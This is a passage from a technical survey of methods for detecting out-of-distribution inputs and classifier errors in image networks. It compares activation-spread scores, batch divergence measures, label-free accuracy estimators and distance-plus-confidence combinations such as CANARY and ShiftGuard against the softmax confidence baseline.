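Extreme values help most with images that look very different from the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photos of house numbers as the OOD data, extreme values alone reached 99.7%, compared with 92.7% for kNN. But on handwritten digits they reached only 79.8%, while kNN reached 94.3% and the two combined reached 91.3%. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, adding extreme values made kNN slightly worse.

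The method uses a fixed balance between its two parts, which Rajasekaran and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest using the kurtosis of the scores to set the balance in future. In a separate test on 500 document images, the combination misclassified 39 and kNN 79.

### What average pooling removes

In many image networks, the embedding is the average of each channel over all positions, an operation called global average pooling. A channel with 49 positions may have an activation of 1 everywhere, or 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1 in both cases, so no score computed from the embedding can distinguish them.

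Hassan and colleagues use information from the channels before pooling. One version of their method, DAVIS, replaces each average μ with μ + γσ, where σ is the standard deviation across positions and γ is a constant. With γ = 0.5, the even channel keeps its value of 1, while the peaked channel gets about 4.5. Another version uses only the maximum. Other methods, such as kNN or the energy score, can then use the new vector. The classifier still uses the original embedding, so its answers don't change.

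The table gives average FPR95 on ImageNet for five far-OOD and three near-OOD datasets. SCALE is a later method that, like ReAct, adjusts activations before scoring. The last row uses the version with standard deviations, combined with kNN or SCALE depending on the network.

| Score | Swin-B, far | Swin-B, near | ConvNeXt-B, far | ConvNeXt-B, near | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
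| MSP | 61.3 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
| kNN distance | 69.1 | 83.4 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 64.2 | 80.9 |
| ReAct | 59.4 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 80.2 | 34.6 | 82.8 |
| SCALE | 97.6 | 97.2 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 24.8 | 78.2 |
| DAVIS | 37.2 | 59.0 | 39.4 | 70.6 | 22.8 | 76.3 |

The spread of activations across an image evidently carries information that the average loses. On Swin-B, using the spread lowered kNN's FPR95 by 32 points on the far datasets and 24 on the near ones. On ResNet-50, the gain over SCALE was only about 2 points. Hassan and colleagues report a 25% improvement on Swin-B, which is a relative reduction from 49.6% for the best earlier method to 37.2%.

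Even with DAVIS, all three networks accepted more than half of the near-OOD images. Hassan and colleagues also left Mahalanobis distance out of the comparison because of its computational demands and limited gains. In Müller and Hein's tests, the Mahalanobis score with embeddings scaled to length one had the best average, so it would have been an important method to include.

The choice of statistic matters too. When Hassan and colleagues tried the median and the entropy of the activations, FPR95 often exceeded 95%, which is no better than guessing. The best γ ranged from 0.5 to 3 across networks and datasets, and they chose it using images with added noise as stand-ins for OOD data. The method doesn't directly apply to early vision transformers, which take their embedding from a special token instead of an average.

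### Five measures for a batch

When many inputs arrive together, we can compare the distribution of their embeddings with that of the reference set. Skewness and excess kurtosis describe the shape of one distribution. For a single measurement X with mean m and standard deviation s,

skewness = E[((X − m)/s)³],

excess kurtosis = E[((X − m)/s)⁴] − 3.

Here E denotes an average. Skewness is positive if the upper tail is longer and negative if the lower tail is longer. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and positive for a heavy-tailed one, because raising deviations from the mean to the fourth power gives extreme values much more weight.

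The other three measures compare two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, with densities p and q, is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

It averages the log-ratio of the densities over draws from P, so swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that is large for two similar points and small for two different ones. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, then

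MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The result is large if points within each distribution resemble each other more than they resemble points in the other one.

The Fréchet distance uses only the means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. (Some authors take the square root of the whole expression.)

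### One Fréchet distance, two different changes

Suppose the reference data follow a standard normal distribution. In batch A, 1% of the values have moved by 10 and the rest haven't changed. The batch's mean is 0.1 and its variance is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1.99, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. Its Fréchet distance from the reference data is 0.1² + 0.41², or about 0.18. In batch B, every value has moved by 0.42. The standard deviation is still 1, and the Fréchet distance is 0.42², which is also about 0.18.

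The other measures separate the two batches. The MMD row uses the kernel e^(−(x−y)²/2).

| Measure | A: 1% moved by 10 | B: all moved by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Skewness | 3.5 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 23.5 | 0 |
| KL of batch from reference | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| KL of reference from batch | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| MMD² | 0.0001 | 0.033 |

The first KL row averages over the batch, so it includes the moved 1%, where the reference density is tiny. The second averages over the reference data, which rarely fall in that region. MMD with this kernel depends mostly on what share of the data has moved, because similarity is already close to zero at a distance of a few units. The choice of divergence therefore determines whether a few extreme inputs or a slight shift in all of them counts for more.

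A distance applied to single inputs would easily catch the moved values in batch A. It would do badly on batch B, where a threshold that flags 5% of the reference data flags only 7% of the batch. But the average of 100 values from batch B will typically lie about four standard errors from zero.

Kurtosis has two weaknesses as a warning sign. It is noisy in small batches, since its standard error for normal data is about √(24/n), or 0.49 for a batch of 100 and 0.05 for a batch of 10,000. A value of 23.5 would stand out in either, but a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the moved inputs. Kurtosis also falls when unusual inputs become common. If 20% of the data move by 10 units, excess kurtosis is about 0.2. If half move, it is −1.8, lower than for normal data, so a monitor that flags only high kurtosis would miss the largest change.

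Kurtosis can also describe the coordinates of a single embedding. In the opening example, it is about 8.5 for the embedding with one coordinate at 9.7 and about zero for the stretched one. In real networks the coordinates have different scales, and in transformers a few of them can be very large on almost every input, so an embedding's kurtosis needs to be compared with the values for normal inputs.

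Small batches inflate the Fréchet distance when embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose we draw 100 embeddings from the idealised 768-dimensional distribution and compare them with that same distribution. The true distance is zero, but 100 points vary along at most 99 directions, so their covariance matrix has zero variance along the rest. This makes the measured distance at least about 980, whereas a real shift of 0.42 in every coordinate would add only about 135. Fréchet distances are therefore comparable only between batches of similar size.

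### From Fréchet distance to accuracy

We might be able to estimate a model's accuracy on an unlabelled batch from how the batch's embeddings differ from those of the training data. Deng and Zheng (2020) tested this idea in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* by making thousands of altered datasets from labelled images. They replaced each image's background with a patch from another photo and applied three random changes, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness. The objects stayed the same, so the original labels still applied and the true accuracy was known.

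Deng and Zheng found a rank correlation of about −0.91 between accuracy and the Fréchet distance from the training data, both for a digit classifier and for a classifier of 12 kinds of objects. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as the distance rises.

They then used the altered datasets to fit two predictors of accuracy. The first was a linear regression on the Fréchet distance, and the second was a small neural network that also used the mean embedding and a summary of the covariance matrix. The table compares the two predictors on real datasets.

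| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Straight line (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The Caltech result shows that a large distance does not always mean low accuracy. Caltech's photos have plain backgrounds, which make them unlike the training photos but easy to classify. The Fréchet distance is therefore large, and the straight line predicts low accuracy. The neural network did better because it also used the direction of the change, and perhaps because some of the altered datasets had plain backgrounds too.

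A simpler predictor measures the share of images with an MSP above a threshold. On the three object datasets, a threshold of 0.7 gave a typical error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the neural network. On digits, the same threshold gave an error of 18 points. Without labels, there is no way to know whether the error on a new dataset will be small or large.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test with a dozen ImageNet classifiers. They fitted predictors of accuracy on artificial changes such as blur and noise. On other artificial changes, the Fréchet distance tied for best, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On six natural changes, including sketches and video frames, it did worse than simply using the model's average MSP as the accuracy estimate, which was off by 9.2 points. MMD was off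 by about 10 points.

The difference of confidences worked best. It is the model's average MSP on familiar data minus its average on the new batch. The simplest version predicts accuracy on the new batch by subtracting this difference from the accuracy on familiar data. For example, if a model has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 85% on familiar data, and its average confidence on a new batch is 65%, the predicted accuracy is 60%. This version had an average error of 7.2 points on the natural changes. Fitting a line from the difference in confidence to the drop in accuracy reduced the error to 5.0 points.

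For comparison, labelling 100 random inputs from the batch estimates the model's accuracy on that batch with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whatever kind of change has occurred. The estimators are most useful where even 100 labels are expensive or slow to obtain.

Predictors of accuracy can also fail badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos selected because a classifier got them wrong. Average confidence overestimated accuracy by 48 points, and the difference of confidences was off by 39. The distance-based predictors did worse than both.

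### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, looked for pairs of altered CIFAR-10 datasets that were equally far from the training data. The datasets in one pair had Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0, but the classifier was right on 61% of the images in one and 47% in the other. Another pair had nearly equal MMD values, but accuracies of 67% and 48%.

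Batches A and B show how this can happen. Suppose a model assigns values above 1 to one class and the rest to another, and was always right before the change. Moving an input leaves its true class the same. In batch B, the shift pushes every value between 0.58 and 1 over the boundary, so the model is now wrong on about 12% of inputs. In batch A, it is wrong on less than 1%. If the boundary is at 4 instead, the model is wrong on about 1% of batch A but only about 0.01% of batch B. The Fréchet distance is the same throughout because its formula doesn't include the boundary.

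Xie and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the classes are within the new batch. They group the embeddings by the model's predicted class and compute

dispersion = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (K − 1) ),

where m_j and μ_j are the size and mean of group j, μ is the mean of the whole batch, and K is the number of classes. The formula needs no reference set. Take two groups of 50 inputs with means at −3 and 3, which gives log 900, or about 6.8. If the groups move in to −1 and 1, dispersion falls to log 100, or about 4.6. If every embedding instead moves by 20 along a direction that the classifier ignores, dispersion stays the same, while the Fréchet distance rises by 400.

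The table shows how well a straight line fitted to each measure predicts the error rate on altered datasets. R² is the share of the variation in error rates that the line explains, averaged over three networks.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

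The Fréchet distance still ranked the datasets well, with rank correlations of about 0.97. This is probably partly because each kind of corruption has five levels of severity, and a stronger corruption tends to both move the embeddings farther and lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested dispersion only on such artificial corruptions, which is also where the Fréchet distance did best for Guillory and colleagues. It is less clear how well dispersion works on natural changes.

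Dispersion worked well even with 50 images. How tightly each group clusters around its own mean had almost no relation to accuracy. Dispersion could also be high for a model that consistently confuses two well-separated classes, because the groups come from the model's predictions, not the true labels. Dispersion also rises with batch size because the formula includes the group sizes, so comparisons again need batches of equal size.

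Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, apply a similar idea to the model's output probabilities. They arrange the probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, then divide its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by the largest value possible. With four inputs and two classes, the score is 1 for confident predictions split evenly between the classes, 0.71 for confident predictions that all go to one class, and 0.5 for probabilities of one half everywhere. The score therefore falls when the model becomes unsure or when its predictions concentrate in a few classes, as they often do when a model does badly on a new dataset.

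On 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a line fitted to this measure had an average R² of 0.98 over six networks, compared with 0.91 for the difference of confidences. For 200 species of birds, the values were 0.99 and 0.68. But a model's answers can also concentrate in one class because most of the batch belongs to that class. Deng and colleagues found the measure reasonably accurate when classes were moderately imbalanced, but treat severe imbalance as a limitation.

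### Assumptions behind the estimates

Every estimate of accuracy made without labels assumes something about what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to labelled reference inputs that resemble the new batch. If a model is right on 95% of daytime photos and 70% of night photos, and the new batch is half night photos, the estimate is 82.5%. This estimate is correct only if the model is still right on 70% of night photos.

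Unlabelled embeddings can't confirm that assumption. If a shop changes which products count as "winter wear", its photos and their embeddings stay the same, so every divergence between old and new photos is zero even though the classifier's accuracy falls. The 2026 paper studies cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty, which makes it harder to find an assumption that fits.

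*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses optimal transport to compare a detector's predictions with the mix of labels in its training data. Optimal transport measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Most of the resulting error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels. However, the training mix could be a poor reference if the true mix of targets has changed. Pham, Huynh and Yin (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, train an evaluator on a pool of existing models so that it can quickly assess a new model on unlabelled data. This assumes that the new model's errors resemble those of the models in the pool.

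### Which inputs will fail?

A batch divergence is one number for the whole batch. Even if we could use it to estimate perfectly that the model is wrong on 53% of the inputs, we would assign every input the same 53% chance of failure. Ranking the inputs within the batch by that score gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

We could try to trace the divergence back to individual inputs by removing some and recomputing it. In batch A, removing the 1% of inputs that moved lowers the Fréchet distance to about zero. But these inputs lie 10 units from the mean, so an ordinary distance score would already have flagged them. In batch B, removing the largest 1% lowers the Fréchet distance only from 0.18 to about 0.16, because the change is spread over every input.

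This would also miss the errors in batch B. With the boundary at 1, the model is wrong on inputs that now lie between 1 and 1.42, well inside the normal range. It is still right on inputs in the upper tail, which contribute most to the divergence, because they were already above the boundary before the shift. To find the errors, we would need to know where each input lies relative to the boundary and how far it has moved. The model's confidence gives some indication of where an input lies, but we can't tell from the unlabelled batch how far any single input has moved.

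## Do these scores find errors that the model's own confidence misses?

A distance score adds to confidence only if it separates right answers from wrong ones among inputs on which the model is equally confident. A score that performs worse than MSP overall can still help if it catches errors that MSP ranks as safe, but even a strong score adds nothing if it catches only the errors MSP already catches. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, at a given level of confidence, models are more overconfident on atypical inputs. This suggests that distance can help, but it doesn't show how many more errors a monitor would catch.

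### Two benchmarks from 2022

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields, each of which had been using its own tests. Their benchmark covers six image datasets. In some tests they added noise or blur to the images, and in others they used new varieties of a known class, such as tulips for a network that had learned "flowers" without seeing any. In a third kind they used entirely new classes, which the network always gets wrong. For the new-class tests, they left out the ordinary images that the network misclassified, so that the results would reflect only the new classes.

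They tested the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for the CIFAR-100 tests.

| Test images | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
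| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The other datasets gave similar results. Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on every test without new classes, but better on most tests that included them. The tests with new classes resemble the usual OOD benchmarks, which may be why distance scores looked so promising on those benchmarks.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons had made MSP look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax function rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. Images with leads of 18 and 25 get the same confidence, so MSP can't rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95. A new score could appear to beat MSP by several points just because of this rounding.

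The second benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), tested only errors on ordinary images. It compared nine scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides. None consistently beat the softmax baseline, and repeating most of the comparison with two other network architectures gave the same result.

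One of the nine, TrustScore, uses distances between embeddings. It divides the distance to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the model classifies a scan as healthy, and the nearest healthy example is 2 units away while the nearest pneumonia example is 6 units away, the score is 3. TrustScore did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that the classes overlapped more in these two datasets. Where classes overlap, both distances tend to be similar, so the ratio stays near 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

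### Later tests of distance alone

More recent comparisons mostly agree. In 2026, Shin and Kim tested 19 scores against MSP on five ImageNet networks. They ran each network on 77 test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, plus ImageNet-A (photos that an earlier classifier got wrong) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of familiar objects). No distance score used alone beat MSP on any network in average AUROC over the 77 sets. TrustScore did beat MSP on one network, Swin-B, when measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve.

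Some individual results differ from the averages. On ObjectNet, a set of photos collected independently of ImageNet, the relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on three of the five networks, including Swin-B (AUROC 0.822 compared with 0.794). It roughly matched MSP on a fourth network and did worse on the fifth (0.782 compared with 0.810). Distance alone can therefore be the better error detector under a natural change in the images, but a user without labels couldn't have known for which networks this was true.

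Some of the distance results also look unreliable. In Shin and Kim's summary, kNN distance has an average AUROC of 0.53 on ConvNeXt-B, but the detailed results range from 0.67 to 0.84, so the average can't be right. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.42, which is worse than guessing, but reached 0.80 on ObjectNet. The comparisons between MSP and combined scores don't depend on these figures.

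### Why most of a distance repeats the confidence

Shin and Kim mainly ask what a distance score can add to MSP. They start from the fact that an embedding can move in many directions with almost no change in MSP, and point out that this remains true with more logits. ViT-B/16's embedding has 768 dimensions, so ImageNet's 1,000 logits could preserve all of it, but MSP would still discard most of it. For example, class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same MSP as 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. For small movements, MSP changes along only one direction in the embedding and stays almost constant along the other 767.

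This shows only that a second score could find errors that the model's confidence misses. The ignored directions could encode the background of a photo or something else unrelated to errors.

Shin and Kim varied three parts of a distance score to find out what is useful. The first was the projection, meaning which directions of the embedding to keep. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the training embeddings vary most, removed the top 512, and called what was left the residual. They also varied the distance measure and the reference set, which was either the whole training set or only the training examples from the class that the model predicts.

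The choice of reference set mattered most when the score was used alone on ViT-B/16. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 points (one point is 0.01), while the choices of projection and distance measure made differences of 2.1 and 1.5 points. But combining the score with MSP reduced the 5.6-point gain to about 0.2 points.

A two-dimensional example shows why this happens. Suppose two classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. The point (0, 0) is far from both means, at 3 units, but the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so MSP already flags it. The point (3, 5) is 5 units from the nearer mean, yet the model's confidence is almost 100%. Only the distance flags this point, because the second coordinate affects the distance but not the class probabilities.

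Shin and Kim conclude that a useful score should remove the directions that separate the classes and measure distance in the rest, but in their own results the removal looks optional. On Swin-B, combining distance with MSP raised AUROC by 0.008, while the combined score's AUROC changed by less than 0.001 whether they removed 512 directions or none. The repeated information apparently does little harm to the combined score. Removing the directions still saves memory, because the monitor stores fewer numbers for each training image.

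The choice of reference set matters more under natural changes. On ImageNet-A, distance from the predicted class improved on MSP for every network, while distance from the whole training set helped less and was slightly worse than MSP for ViT-B/16. An image can be close to the training set as a whole but far from the class the model predicted.

### Heavy tails in the residual

Shin and Kim also measured the shape of the residuals within each class. In the table, kurtosis is the median excess kurtosis over the 1,000 classes. The next three columns give the AUROC for finding errors from the residual alone. They use, in order, a Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix for all classes, a normal distribution with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and the kNN distance within the predicted class. The last column is the rank correlation between how widely a class's residuals scatter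 and how often the network gets that class wrong. DINOv2 is a transformer whose embedding comes from training without labels.

| Network | Kurtosis | Shared matrix | Separate matrices | kNN | Scatter and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.12 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.24 | 0.707 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.04 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.49 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.09 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.64 |
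| EfficientNet-B4 | 1.10 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.61 |
| Swin-B | 2.07 | 0.754 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.61 |

Separate matrices helped the first two networks, whose residuals are nearly normal, and hurt the other four, whose residuals have heavy tails. Shin and Kim argue that this happens because a detailed normal model overfits heavy-tailed data. They recommend kNN because it does well in both groups.

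Dimension could explain the pattern just as well. The residuals of ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 have 256 numbers each, while the others have between 512 and 1,536. Estimating a separate matrix for every class takes more data as the dimension rises, and ResNet-50's residual has more numbers than a typical class has training images. kNN's lead over the shared matrix was about 0.02 on the two light-tailed networks and 0.01 or less on the others, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy tails were the main problem for Mahalanobis distance.

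The correlations in the last column range from 0.44 to 0.64, so classes whose correctly labelled training images scatter widely also tend to have more errors. A high distance score may therefore partly reflect a hard class rather than an unusual image, because even an ordinary image in a scattered class lies far from its neighbours. The score can still help to rank errors across classes, but this class effect doesn't help to find the wrong answers within one class.

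### How CANARY combines the two scores

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, remove the main directions from their embeddings and group the residuals by class.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the predicted class.
3. Find the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. This gives a value between 0 and 1 that is small for unusual images.
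4. Convert MSP in the same way, into the share of correctly classified validation images with equal or lower confidence.
5. Compute w ln(MSP share) + (1 − w) ln(distance share), and treat low totals as likely errors.

They chose the weight w on ordinary validation images, without using any from the changed test sets. The weight ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the ImageNet networks.

With a weight of 0.95 on MSP, distance has little influence. Suppose an image has an MSP share of 0.5, and its distance share falls from a typical 0.5 to 0.01, meaning that only 1% of correctly classified validation images lie farther out. This lowers the total as much as a fall in the MSP share from 0.5 to 0.41 would. With a weight of 0.70, the same change in distance lowers the total as much as a fall in the MSP share to 0.09 would.

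The next table shows how many AUROC points CANARY gained over MSP. The networks are ordered by how well MSP finds their errors on ordinary images.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Weight on MSP | Gain, 77 sets | Gain, ImageNet-A | Gain, ImageNet-R | Gain, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
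| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

The gains are small where MSP is already good. Averaged over the 77 sets, CANARY lowered the error rate among accepted images by about 0.04 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and about 0.95 points on EfficientNet-B4. On ImageNet-R, it lowered EfficientNet-B4's error rate by 3.2 points.

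Shin and Kim call this pattern the headroom law, but they present it as an observation about nine ImageNet networks, not a result they can derive. Kurtosis predicts the gain less well. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 have almost the same kurtosis, but EfficientNet-B4 gained about seven times as much.

Two ViT-B/16 networks that differ only in their fine-tuning support the pattern. The one with the better MSP gained 0.08 points and the other gained 0.42. Judging by their accuracies, 84.5% and 85.1%, these are probably the two transformers that Müller and Hein compared. In their tests, the Mahalanobis distance detected OOD images far better on the first network. If these are the same networks, the one whose distances worked better for OOD detection gained less from using distance to find errors.

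### What 382 out of 385 means

Across five networks with 77 test sets each, CANARY matched or improved the area under MSP's risk-coverage curve in 382 of 385 cases. It matched or improved MSP's AUROC in 379 cases, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. Other scores that did well on some test sets failed badly on others. For example, TrustScore's AUROC was 0.13 below MSP's in its worst case.

The 385 cases are narrower evidence than their number suggests, because 375 of them are artificial corruptions whose test sets show the same underlying photos, so they are far from independent. The high weight on MSP also keeps CANARY close to MSP on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, so large losses were unlikely there regardless of what the distance measured.

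On networks trained on CIFAR-100, the gains were small again. CANARY matched or beat MSP on all 75 corrupted test sets for a ResNet-18, but on only 61 of 75 for a WideResNet, where it lost by at most 0.0004 on the other 14. Distance alone usually loses, but on the WideResNet Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.787 for MSP and 0.788 for CANARY. Giving MSP a high weight protects a monitor from a poor distance score, but also limits how much a good one can improve it.

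CANARY also can't detect an image whose confidence and residual both look typical of the wrong class, as Shin and Kim acknowledge.

### When adding distance makes things worse

In *ShiftGuard*, adding a distance score to the model's confidence clearly reduced the number of errors caught. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The distance score measured how far an embedding lay from the average embedding of the predicted class. A logistic regression combined it with MSP and with the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes.

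The table shows how many errors remained when the monitor accepted different shares of the test images.

| Score | AUROC | 50% accepted | 70% accepted | 80% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

The distance was somewhat informative, averaging 0.71 for wrong answers and 0.56 for right ones. But including it led to more than four times as many errors in the half of the images ranked safest. Combining only MSP and entropy gave an AUROC of 0.924, so the distance caused the drop. Resampling the test images gave a range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop in AUROC. That range doesn't cover variation between training runs, because the experiment used only one.

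The worse ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* used labelled calibration images to choose thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence across all the rules tested. With 1,000 calibration images, MSP accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-part score accepted 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, MSP accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-part score met the requirement.

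Extra information can make a score worse, and one explanation the paper offers is that confidence is very unevenly distributed. In the data used to fit the combination, MSP averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074. Images with confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 therefore differ by only about 0.01 standard deviations, even if the second is much safer, while their distances can easily differ by a whole standard deviation. In a weighted sum, the distance can then reorder the most confident images almost at random. This explanation fits the table, where the damage is greatest among the safest half and nearly gone at 90%, but the paper didn't test it directly.

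The regression was also fitted to predict the probability of an error, and well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a good ranking. The three-part score had a lower calibration error than the combination of MSP and entropy (0.019 compared with 0.026), even though it was much worse at separating errors from correct answers. Bernhardt and colleagues show this with two simulated models that rank their answers identically. Both have an AUROC of 0.82 for errors, but one is well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02, and the other is badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.45.

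### Distances from a second network

The embedding can also come from a different network than the classifier. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tested this with Embedding Density, a method that accepts a classifier's answer if enough ImageNet training images lie within a set distance of the new image. For six classifiers, they computed the distances with several separate networks, including DINOv2. They tuned the number of neighbours and the distance limit on part of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photos for the same classes. They then tested the method on the rest of ImageNet-V2 and on ObjectNet.

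They measured how much accuracy rises as the filter accepts fewer images. Their main measure is 0 if the filter does no better than accepting everything and 1 if every accepted answer is right at every level of acceptance. No filter can reach 1 for a classifier that makes errors. The transformer DeiT-Base classified 69.6% of the ImageNet-V2 test photos correctly, so even a filter that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would score only about 0.81.

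The filter scored 0.45 for DeiT-Base when it used DINOv2 embeddings. This means accuracy among accepted images, averaged over acceptance rates from 10% to 100%, rose from about 70% to 83%. The filter scored only 0.19 with embeddings from MobileNet-V2, a small network. Combining several embedding networks gave 0.36, worse than DINOv2 alone.

A gain over accepting every image doesn't show that Kazanskii and Kasianov's filter catches errors MSP would miss, because thresholding MSP also raises accuracy among accepted images. The filter may add new information, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and may capture features that the classifier doesn't. But the filter ignores the classifier's answer. It gives a photo of a cat the same score whether the classifier outputs "cat" or "dog", so it can only measure how unusual the photo is, not whether the answer fits it. Showing what the filter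 adds would require testing it in combination with MSP.

### Why the results differ

CANARY and *ShiftGuard* appear to contradict each other, but their tests differed. *ShiftGuard* used only ordinary images, on which MSP already had an AUROC of 0.923. Most of CANARY's gains came from changed images, on networks where MSP's AUROC averaged between 0.83 and 0.85. Shin and Kim's results for CIFAR-100 also suggest that small convolutional networks have little to gain, since the residual distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57 on them, compared with about 0.75 on transformers.

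This could explain why *ShiftGuard* found no gain, but not the four-point loss. How the scores are combined is a more likely explanation. CANARY converts both scores to shares before combining them, which spreads out the crowded top of the confidence scale. It then chooses the weight that gives the best ranking. If the distance were pure noise, this procedure would tend to put nearly all the weight on MSP.

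Shin and Kim provide some direct evidence that how a score is combined with the model's confidence matters. They tested a score that measures how much of an embedding is lost when it is rebuilt from the main directions of the data. An existing rule multiplies MSP by one minus the percentile of this loss, so an image with a confidence of 0.99 and a loss at the 50th percentile gets 0.495, while one with a confidence of 0.60 and a loss at the 10th percentile gets 0.54 and ranks as safer. This rule lowered AUROC by between 5.6 and 10.6 points on four networks. With CANARY's method of combining the two, the same kind of score lowered AUROC by at most 2.7 points, and it slightly improved on MSP in two of eight tests.

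The amount of data also differed. *ShiftGuard* fitted its three-part combination on 1,000 images containing 76 errors and computed each class average from fewer than 100 images. CANARY chose a single weight using 25,000 images at a time, with almost 4,000 errors for ViT-B/16, and took its neighbours from the full training set. Unlike the distance to a class average, its kNN distance can also follow a class that forms several clusters. Running CANARY's combination with *ShiftGuard*'s distance, and *ShiftGuard*'s combination with CANARY's distance, would show which of these differences matters most.

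A score that doesn't use distance shows a similar pattern. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, and measured how much the model's answer and confidence changed. On unaltered test images, this score was worse than MSP at finding errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

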